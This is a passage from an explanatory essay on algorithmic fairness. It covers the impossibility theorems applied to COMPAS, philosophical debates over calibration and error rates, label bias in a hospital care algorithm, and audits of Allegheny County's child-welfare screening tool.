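- FPR: the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders flagged)

Any three of these determine the fourth. In a group of *N* people:

1. *Np* people reoffend, and the tool flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them.
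2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so there are *Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags.
3. *N*(1 − *p*) people do not reoffend. Dividing the number of false flags by this number gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

The result is:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and misses 40% of reoffenders in each of two groups, whose base rates are 50% and 20%. The formula gives a false positive rate of 40% for the first group (1 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6) and 10% for the second (0.25 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6).

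Counting people gives the same answer. In 100 people from the group with the higher base rate, 50 reoffend and the tool flags 30 of them. At 60% precision, it must flag 50 people in all, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend, or 40%. In 100 people from the other group, 20 reoffend and the tool flags 12 of them. At the same precision, it must flag 20 people in all, so it wrongly flags eight of the 80 who do not reoffend, or 10%.

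The court could remove this gap by changing how the tool treats the group with the higher base rate, but another gap would open.

| | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with a 20% base rate | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Group with a 50% base rate, if precision and false negatives match | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| The same group, if both error rates match | 86% | 40% | 10% |
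| The same group, if precision and false positives match | 60% | 85% | 10% |

If both error rates are equal across the two groups, a flag is much stronger evidence against someone in one group than in the other. Equalizing precision and the false positive rate instead means missing 85% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate.

In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have had equal precision and equal error rates. But the formula does not fix the size of each gap. With the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, COMPAS would have had a false positive rate of about 27% for white defendants. The actual rate was 23%, mostly because COMPAS missed so many white reoffenders.

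### The same conflict in risk scores

Chouldechova's formula applies once someone has set a cut-off for flagging people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in each group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
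- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score must equal its base rate. Suppose that in two groups, reoffenders average 60% and everyone else averages 40%. In the group where half the people reoffend, the overall average is 50%, which matches the base rate. In the group where 20% reoffend, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40%, or 44%, which is more than twice the base rate. The only averages that work for both groups are 100% for reoffenders and 0% for everyone else, and these require perfect prediction.

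Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their results apply to judges' estimates as well as to software, so a court can't avoid the conflict by getting rid of COMPAS.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out, however, that the court could combine a calibrated score with equal error rates. Error rates depend on the cut-off as well as the score. The court could set a higher cut-off for the group with the higher base rate and, to equalise both error rates, choose some people at random. But a flag would then mean different things for different groups, and two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.

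Developers who ignore fairness altogether also end up favouring one side of the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved that in many settings, training a system only to predict well makes it calibrated across groups, which is Northpointe's standard. They also found that the closer the system comes to the best possible predictions, the more strongly it violates equal error rates.

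### The Pokémon theorem

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair while the two groups' data differ, because there is always another criterion that the system fails. An auditor therefore cannot get round the earlier results by checking a list of criteria that do not conflict.

Many fairness criteria compare an average across two groups. Let *X* be the data about a person, and let *c*(*X*) be the quantity that the auditor wants to compare, such as 1 if the system flags the person and 0 if it does not. The system meets the criterion if:

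average of *c*(*X*) in group *a* = average of *c*(*X*) in group *b*

Groups can have equal averages and still differ. Suppose half the people in one group earn £10,000 and half earn £30,000, while everyone in the other earns £20,000. An auditor who compares average incomes will find no difference. Comparing the averages of squared incomes would reveal the difference, but other groups could pass both tests and fail a third. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that however many such tests are added, there can be groups that pass them all and fail a further one, even if the groups have equal base rates.

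The theorem makes the strong assumption that any difference between the groups' data could be a kind of unfairness. The difference that an auditor fails to check might be one that nobody has reason to care about, such as how often people's incomes end in a seven. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that an auditor can fully check some limited families of criteria. An auditor can therefore answer the theorem by explaining why a particular family covers everything that matters, but not by saying only that the system passed 20 tests.

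In practice, a short list of criteria may also capture most of the difference. When the researchers tried the method on COMPAS data, the difference that remained after two criteria was too small to measure. But they had chosen those criteria to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible, and a court would have no particular reason to think they were the ones that mattered morally.

Matsui Smola and Smola also calculated how much fairness a useful system has to give up. For yes-or-no decisions, they measure unfairness as the gap between the groups in how often the system flags people, plus the gap in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. They measure usefulness by how much more often the system flags people who have the outcome than people who do not. Unfairness must be at least usefulness multiplied by the difference in the groups' base rates.

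For example, the version of the court's tool with equal error rates flags 60% of reoffenders and 10% of other people in both groups, so its usefulness is 50 percentage points. The base rates differ by 30 percentage points, so the unfairness must be at least 15 points. It is exactly 15, because the tool flags 35% of one group and 20% of the other. If the court ignored the tool for a random half of defendants and released everyone in that half, the usefulness and the unfairness would both fall by half.

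On a graph, these trade-offs form a straight line up to the most useful system that still has equal error rates. Beyond that point, the curve bends and each gain in usefulness means giving up more fairness. In the researchers' tests on three data sets, the extra usefulness came only from the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

Whether all of this should be called "unfairness" is debatable. A tool that made no mistakes would flag 50% of one group and 20% of the other, and by this measure its unfairness would be 30 points. People who think fairness requires equal flagging rates would accept that description, but those who think a court should treat people according to what they will do would probably call the tool perfectly fair, even if the conditions that produced the different base rates are unfair.

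### Does a conflict make the choice a value judgement?

A theorem like the fairness theorems can force a choice without requiring a moral reason for it. For example, no flat map of the world can show both areas and angles correctly, so mapmakers have to choose between them. They can preserve angles for a sailor plotting a course, or areas for a pupil comparing the sizes of countries.

Choosing between the rows of the court's table requires a moral reason, because the choice determines who will bear the tool's mistakes. This would be true even if the criteria were compatible, since a court that required equal false positive rates would still be judging what it owed to innocent people in each group. Because of the theorems, the court also can't avoid ranking the criteria simply by demanding all of them.

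A court also can't rank the options by fairness metrics alone. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon statistics lecture, imagines a judge who rolls a 20-sided die for each defendant and jails only those for whom it lands on 1. Error rates are equal across groups, at 5% for false positives and 95% for false negatives, but few people would want such a judge. A court can discard any option that is worse than another on both accuracy and fairness, but the lecture calls the choice among the rest politically and ethically fraught.

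Some people draw the stronger conclusion that every system must be unfair in some way. This follows only if each of the conflicting criteria is a requirement of fairness. If only one of them is, a system that meets it may be entirely fair even if it fails the others.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021) defends this way out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. In Hedden's example, each person randomly receives a weighted coin and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coins will land heads, an algorithm uses the number on each label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

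Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
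| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm ignores which room people are in, and no other method could be expected to predict better, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet it meets only one of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden lists, calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because more of the coins there have a chance of heads close to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria it fails is necessary for fairness.

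This is a good argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of bias, but it does not show that they are irrelevant. Hedden accepts that they may be evidence that something is wrong. He also distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it; a court, for example, could use a fair prediction cruelly.

In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues object that the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas COMPAS scores depend on what other people did. Developers cannot release the same defendant 1,000 times and count the crimes, so they use data on similar defendants. Viganò and colleagues argue that people have some claim to be treated as individuals, which such scores may violate, and that fairness may then require something extra, such as equal error rates.

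Hedden partly anticipates this with a second case, in which an algorithm predicts real behaviour, such as loan defaults, and people are again randomly assigned to the two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody would say that the algorithm was unfair to people because of their room. Viganò and colleagues could reply that rooms are unlike races, since no one has a history of suffering for being in room B. Viganò and colleagues show that Hedden's conclusion may not apply to COMPAS, but they would need a further argument to show that defendants like these are owed equal error rates.

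### Calibrated for whom?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that calibration does not guarantee that a score means the same thing whoever receives it, because everyone belongs to many groups. Calibration seems important because it appears to offer that guarantee. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups. The table shows the share of each group who have the outcome.

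| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race, since 80% of Black people and 80% of white people with a score of 8 have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, since 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women with that score have the outcome. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if a judge thinks of her as white, 67.5% if the judge thinks of her as a woman, and 70% if the judge considers her race, age and sex together.

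Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the algorithm for more groups would help, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group. With any other predictor, someone could define a group that contains only the people it got wrong.

COMPAS scores in Broward County were not calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men whom the tool rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. A judge who knew only that the scores were calibrated by race could easily have overestimated the danger from a woman with a high score.

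Hu applies the same objection to other criteria that compare groups, so it does not favour ProPublica's side, but it does undermine the idea that calibration is the neutral choice. Every imperfect score is miscalibrated for some group, so somebody has to decide, on grounds other than statistics, which groups to calibrate for. The usual reason for starting with race is that courts have a history of treating people worse because of it, which is a good reason but a moral and historical one.

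### Does the right criterion depend on the setting?

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also questions calibration, by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. It argues that people do not normally think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that it is hard to see why software should be different.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that fairness requires calibration in some cases but not others. They define unfairness as a kind of discrimination that, among other things, leaves members of one social group worse off than others. They consider it unfair when a recommendation system gives people scores that are not calibrated between groups and members of one group can expect worse results from relying on the scores. They see no discrimination when a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores but the error rates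 are equal and neither group is worse off as a result.

This suggests asking who acts on a score and what happens to people when it is wrong. Someone who relies on a score to make their own decision strongly wants it to mean what it appears to mean. A defendant has no use for the score, and cares more about whether the court will jail innocent people like them. Matsui Smola and Smola similarly suggest that courts may have most reason to equalise error rates, and employers to select the same share of applicants from each group.

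People may disagree even within one setting, because a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about false positives and a possible victim has reason to care about false negatives. Knowing the setting can rule out some criteria, but officials may still have to choose between several with good arguments for them, as Amsterdam's officials did when they built software to select welfare applications for investigation.

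### Changing what surrounds the algorithm

The theorems treat the groups' base rates and the consequences of a flag as fixed. Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that reformers should try to change both. Green calls the usual approach "formal" algorithmic fairness because it considers only whether the system treats like cases alike at the moment of decision. A university that judged all applicants by the same grades would pass this test, even if some had gone to much worse schools because of racial inequality.

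"Substantive" algorithmic fairness addresses the social conditions around the decision. Green recommends reducing both the inequalities that lead to different base rates and the harm to people who receive unfavourable decisions. If fewer people in the group with the higher base rate grew up in conditions that lead to arrests, the base rates would move closer together and the mathematical conflict would shrink. If a flag led to an offer of help instead of jail, a false positive would do much less harm. Chouldechova notes that some courts already use risk scores to decide who should get support.

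Green's approach makes the impossibility of fairness matter less but does not remove it, although Green describes the approach as an escape. As long as base rates differ, a programme that offers help will still make mistakes at different rates for different groups, and if places are limited, people will still argue about who should get them. Social inequalities also take years to reduce, and a court has to decide this week whether to release someone. The approach also requires more value judgements, because people have to decide which inequalities are unjust and who should pay to reduce them.

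Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading textbook on fairness in machine learning, goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges. He says that asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is "effectively a category error", because its statistical properties reveal little about what happens to people.

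Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, and defendants might still be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product can predict who will do a job well. One video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background, so it could be useless even if it treated every race equally.

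"Category error" seems too strong, though. Narayanan accepts that companies and governments have fixed some discriminatory algorithms, and mentions that Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program after finding it was biased against women. The textbook treats fairness metrics as diagnostics, which can indicate that the wider system may be discriminatory but should not be targets in themselves. On that view, ProPublica's error rates were a good reason to investigate Broward County's courts, but equalising them would not have been enough to make the courts fair.

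Narayanan also doubts that officials can settle their values first and then choose a metric to match. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators usually discover how much they value one goal over another only when they compare actual policies. An official who can't say in general whether precision matters more than error rates might still have a firm view about missing 85% of reoffenders in one group. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how far to go in correcting a disparity, and that a clever argument for a criterion will achieve little if the public rejects it.

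Some evidence on that question doesn't involve comparing groups. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. People thought even short stays in jail were very harmful, so most risk tools look poor by this standard. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention, whatever their race.

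## Whether choosing the outcome to predict is a technical or a policy decision

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS's mistakes, but both used later arrests to measure reoffending. If someone with a low score committed burglaries and was never caught, both counted the score as correct. The fairness theorems can't reveal such errors because they take the developers' chosen outcome as given. Studies of software in hospitals and child protection show how much that choice can matter.

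### A score for need that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates from the late 2010s, organisations applied this kind of software to about 200 million Americans a year.

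*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

The software predicted each patient's care costs for the following year. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

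The researchers also had the patients' health records, so they could check whether people with the same score were equally ill. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Yet the software predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether the scores were calibrated for cost would have found little wrong.

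The scores misrepresented health because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations for the gap, such as poor transport, competing demands from work, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices.

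This is an example of label bias, in which the target variable, also called the label, differs systematically from the outcome people care about.

To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

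A hospital could not have used this procedure to choose patients, because it relied on illnesses recorded during the year the software was meant to predict. The procedure also swapped patients based on race. It measures how large the disparity was, but not what a better model would achieve.

### Three models with different targets

The researchers therefore trained three new models, identical except for the outcome each one predicted. One of these outcomes was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

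| Model trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a hospital can't decide which outcome to predict by comparing the models' accuracy. The models differed by less than five percentage points on each of the three outcomes, but the share of Black patients almost doubled between the first model and the last.

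When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. The researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random from those with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

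### Was cost a bad measure, or was the goal unclear?

On one reading, the manufacturer made a technical mistake. Cost lacked construct validity as a measure of need because it also reflected how easily people could get care, and a better measure removed most of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues say label biases are fixable, and their repair required no new learning method or special rule for Black patients.

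The table supports this reading for total cost. A hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients would have done better to predict chronic illnesses, and one that wanted to prevent emergencies would have done better to predict avoidable costs.

On the other reading, somebody first had to decide what "need" meant, which is what the two doctors in the earlier example disagreed about. Suppose a programme has one place left and three candidates, and the hospital knows everything that will happen to each of them in the coming year.

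| | Active chronic illnesses | Emergency and hospital costs without the programme | Costs the programme would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Bill | 2 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Carol | 3 | $9,000 | $7,000 |

Ana is the sickest, Bill will have the highest avoidable costs, and Carol would benefit most, at least financially, so each definition of need selects a different person.

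Obermeyer and colleagues recognise that several targets were reasonable. They include total cost among these, because the programme was partly meant to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might have gained most from it. But they point out that care management mainly works by preventing emergencies and can increase spending on primary care and help at home.

Hospitals usually assume that the patients with the greatest needs will also benefit most. Testing this assumption is harder than predicting illness, because researchers have to estimate what would happen to each patient with and without the programme.

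The evidence therefore supports treating the flaw in total cost as a technical problem, but the choice of its replacement as a policy decision, because that choice depends on what the programme is for. The chronic-illness model selects patients with more chronic illness but fewer emergencies than the avoidable-cost model does, and it selects more Black patients.

Counting illnesses may also repeat the original error in a milder form. Doctors can't diagnose people who never visit them, so patients with poor access to care may look healthier than they are.

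### How extra data can make label bias worse

Developers often give a model all the data they have and expect training to filter out whatever doesn't help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can make predictions worse when the label is biased.

Suppose two men each had two arrests last year, but police catch half of all offences in one man's neighbourhood and a fifth in the other's. Suppose also that people commit an average of six offences a year, and that anyone above or below this average tends to move halfway back towards it.

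| | Man in the heavily policed area | Man in the lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offences this year | 5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests this year | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both men the same score. If developers add the neighbourhood, the model will predict arrests more accurately, but it will rate the man likely to commit fewer offences as more dangerous.

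Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If, among people who are alike on all the model's other inputs, an extra input is associated with more of the recorded outcome but less of the real one, or the reverse, leaving it out generally improves predictions of the real outcome. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the input has a linear effect on the prediction. If mistakes in the records are purely random, more data generally helps, as is usually assumed.

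They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' patient records. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 available inputs and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients. A hospital that had no better target than cost could therefore have done less harm by using only the inputs on current health.

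This problem is hard to detect because developers can compare an input with the recorded outcome but usually not with the real one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the real outcome for a small sample, even one too small to train a model. Where that is impossible, developers can simulate the real outcome under a range of assumptions and see whether their choice of inputs changes.

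The researchers tried the second method on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, using real records of later arrests and simulated offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than similar people arrested elsewhere, and worsened them if they were sufficiently more likely to. Which of these is true is a factual question, so a court could in principle settle it without discussing values. In practice, the court has no record of unreported crimes, so it has to decide whether it would rather risk wrongly including the neighbourhood or wrongly leaving it out.

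### Predicting a decision by the same agency

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child neglect, staff known as screeners decide whether to investigate. The tool predicts how likely a court is to order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a call alleges abuse, so the tool doesn't affect those cases.

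Removal is a proxy for serious maltreatment, which nobody can observe directly. But a removal also depends on what investigators notice, what they recommend and what a judge accepts. If investigators were quicker to recommend removal for poor families than for others in the same circumstances, the tool would rate poor families as more dangerous.

Screeners may also be looking for something other than what the tool predicts. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that the tool predicts foster care as a proxy for long-term maltreatment, while workers concentrate on whether the child is safe now. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, watched a caseworker handle a report about a child with a long history in the county's records. The tool gave the highest possible score, 20, but the caseworker wanted to close the report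 because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve nothing.

The first version of the tool included a second model, which predicted whether anyone would report the family again if the county did not investigate. This target depends less on the agency's decisions and more on who makes reports. Caseworkers told Cheng and colleagues that people report Black families too readily. One spoke of a white boy who needed nine root canals, and thought his dentist had failed to report this because of the boy's race.

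How much an imperfect target matters also depends on what people do with the score. The county's Hello Baby programme uses another predictive model to identify families with newborns who might benefit from support. *AI Mismatches* argues that this model needs only moderate accuracy to be useful. As in Green's argument about courts, a mistaken offer of help does less harm than a mistaken investigation.

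### One family, four possible displays

In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used data supplied by the county to examine a version of the tool in use in 2021, mostly analysing calls from 2010 to 2014. The ACLU argues that design choices that seemed technical acted as policy decisions, including choices made after the model had produced its predictions.

The tool ranks children by estimated risk and divides them into 20 equal-sized groups, so a score of 20 means that the child's estimated risk is in the top 5%. Courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score, so it does not mean removal is almost certain.

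The auditors imagine a family with three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old. The county could show the screener:

- all three scores
- the score of the child the call is about, which is 5
- the highest score in the family, which is 18
- a label for the whole household, which would be "high risk"

Under the county's rules, the screener would see the label. The county investigates high-risk households unless a supervisor overrides the rule. All four displays use the same predictions, but a screener who saw only the 5 would probably be much less worried.

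A household label makes high scores more common. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If three siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one scored that high would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. The real figure is lower because siblings share much of their history, but larger families still have more chances to get the label.

In the auditors' data, the rule would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Children's individual scores were much more alike across the two groups, except at the very top and bottom of the scale. Family size did not explain the difference, because Black households had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

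The county has reason to consider the whole family, since its policy of assessing every child named in a call is older than the tool, and a 15-year-old at serious risk needs protection even if the caller was worried about a younger sibling. But the screener would also have seen the 15-year-old's score if the tool had shown all three. Choosing one label meant deciding that the child with the highest score should determine how the county treats the family.

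### Two pairs in a thousand

The tool's developers judged it mainly by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed than to a randomly chosen child whom no court removed, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

The version the ACLU examined had an AUC of 0.739. When the auditors retrained it without data from the juvenile probation system, the AUC fell to 0.737. In 1,000 pairs of children where one had the predicted outcome and the other did not, the tool would put about 737 in the right order instead of 739.

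In 27% of the calls about Black households, somebody in the household had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of the calls about other households. Among families with such a record, removing the probation data reduced the share labelled high risk by more than 10%. The auditors argue that choosing to keep the data was a policy decision because the models with and without it had almost the same AUC, an example of model multiplicity.

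When they removed every fact that a family could never change, such as whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or eligible for public benefits, the AUC stayed at 0.737. Among calls that named at least five people, the removal narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and other households recommended for investigation from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, so these inputs were not the main cause of the gap.

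The AUC measures how well the tool predicts removals, so nobody can tell from it whether probation data help to predict maltreatment. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result means that including the data could even make those predictions worse, for instance if the records mainly reflected where police patrol. But the records could also contain useful information about danger to a child. To find out, the county would need evidence about maltreatment that didn't come from its own removal decisions.

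### The case for the tool

The tool's supporters compare it with how screeners worked before. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), a team that included the tool's developers, point out that reading the case histories of everyone named in a call could take hours. A score could help the county focus on the children at greatest risk and spare other families needless investigations.

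Screeners already had access to most of the same records, but little guidance on how to use them. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that screeners also seldom found out what happened to a child after their decision, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes.

The ACLU quotes an ethical analysis that the county commissioned in 2017. The analysis described predictive tools in general as "more accurate than any alternative" and "more transparent than alternatives", and the county made similar claims for its own tool in its response. The analysis also acknowledged that people might have no way to keep their records out of the databases.

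Accuracy is a good reason to use a tool that predicts the right thing, but accuracy can't show that removal is the right thing to predict. The claim about transparency is partly convincing, because the county shared its records and the model's weights, which let the ACLU do the kind of audit that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. However, screeners don't see the exact values behind a score, and many families may not know that the tool exists.

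### What happened to racial disparities

The county also commissioned an independent evaluation, published in 2019. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. It narrowed the racial gap in investigations but possibly widened the gap in accuracy.

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), a campaign group, considered the narrower gap between Black and white children poor progress because it came partly from the county opening cases on more white families. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether those white children needed help or the county was interfering in more families than before.

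Cheng and colleagues used data from the same period to estimate what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county says it never uses the tool this way.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
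| Workers with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The gap was less than half as large with workers making the decisions as it would have been with the tool alone. The researchers observed and interviewed 13 workers, and several thought that the tool exaggerated the danger in families with long public records and corrected for this. The cut-off of 15 produced one of the largest gaps of any cut-off the researchers tried, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

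Screeners also seem to notice when the tool is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a technical fault produced some incorrect scores. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, screeners' decisions generally moved closer to the tool's advice after the county introduced the tool, but screeners were less likely to follow that advice when the score was wrong.

The most detailed evidence in the tool's favour comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues, who analysed 79,725 neglect calls from 2010 to 2019. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool, and they still work with the county. The team found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, roughly half. The evidence on removals was weaker in their preferred comparison,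 which used abuse calls as a control group.

In their simplest comparison, the investigation rate fell for Black children and hardly changed for white children, which doesn't suggest that the county narrowed the gap simply by investigating more white families. But Cheng and colleagues' figures show both rates rising after the tool was introduced. The two studies use different starting years, and one counts calls while the other counts children, so the explanation for the narrower gap depends partly on the baseline. The overall gap in investigations widened again in later years, though the improvement lasted among the highest-risk calls.

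A smaller gap could be harmful if Black children were at greater risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore used a recent method by Baron and colleagues to estimate how differently an agency treats children with the same potential for future maltreatment. By this measure, the gap fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also had to use a proxy for maltreatment, and chose placement in foster care within six months. By this measure, missed cases became rarer for both Black and white children. They say the measure assumes that courts remove only children who are truly victims, which they accept may not always be true. Because the tool predicts removals, counting removals is also likely to produce results favourable to it. They partly addressed this by also counting investigations that confirmed no allegation, which fell by 18% for both groups.

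An experiment in another county avoids much of this problem. In *Better Together?* (2025), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Chris Mills randomised child protection workers' access to scores from a similar tool, which also predicted removal within two years. As Rittenhouse and colleagues report, access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. It also reduced racial disparities in contact with the agency, especially among low-risk children, although only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black.

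Hospital injuries are a better test than removals because the child protection agency doesn't decide whether they happen. This is good evidence that a tool with an imperfect target can still help workers protect children. But an agency that judged itself only by injuries would miss much of the neglect that Allegheny's tool is meant to find, as well as the distress that needless investigations cause.

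## Whether optimising one metric pushes out others

The danger of judging an agency by injuries alone is an example of a wider worry, that optimising one number pushes out everything else. People who warn of this may mean any of three things:

- **Trade-off:** the system that does best on one measure may not do best on another.
- **Goodhart's law:** once people put pressure on a measure, it may stop tracking what it was meant to stand for.
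- **Multitasking:** when an organisation rewards the tasks it measures, its staff may put less effort into the tasks it doesn't.

A trade-off depends only on which options are available, so it can exist even if nobody changes their behaviour, whereas multitasking always involves people responding to rewards. Evidence for one of these claims therefore does not necessarily support the others.

### Accuracy against speed

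Suppose the benefits office can choose between two rules for deciding claims. Rule P decides 90% of cases correctly and takes 20 days, while Rule Q decides 84% correctly and takes 8 days. P is six percentage points more accurate but makes everyone wait 12 days longer, so it is better only if each percentage point of accuracy is worth more than two extra days of waiting.

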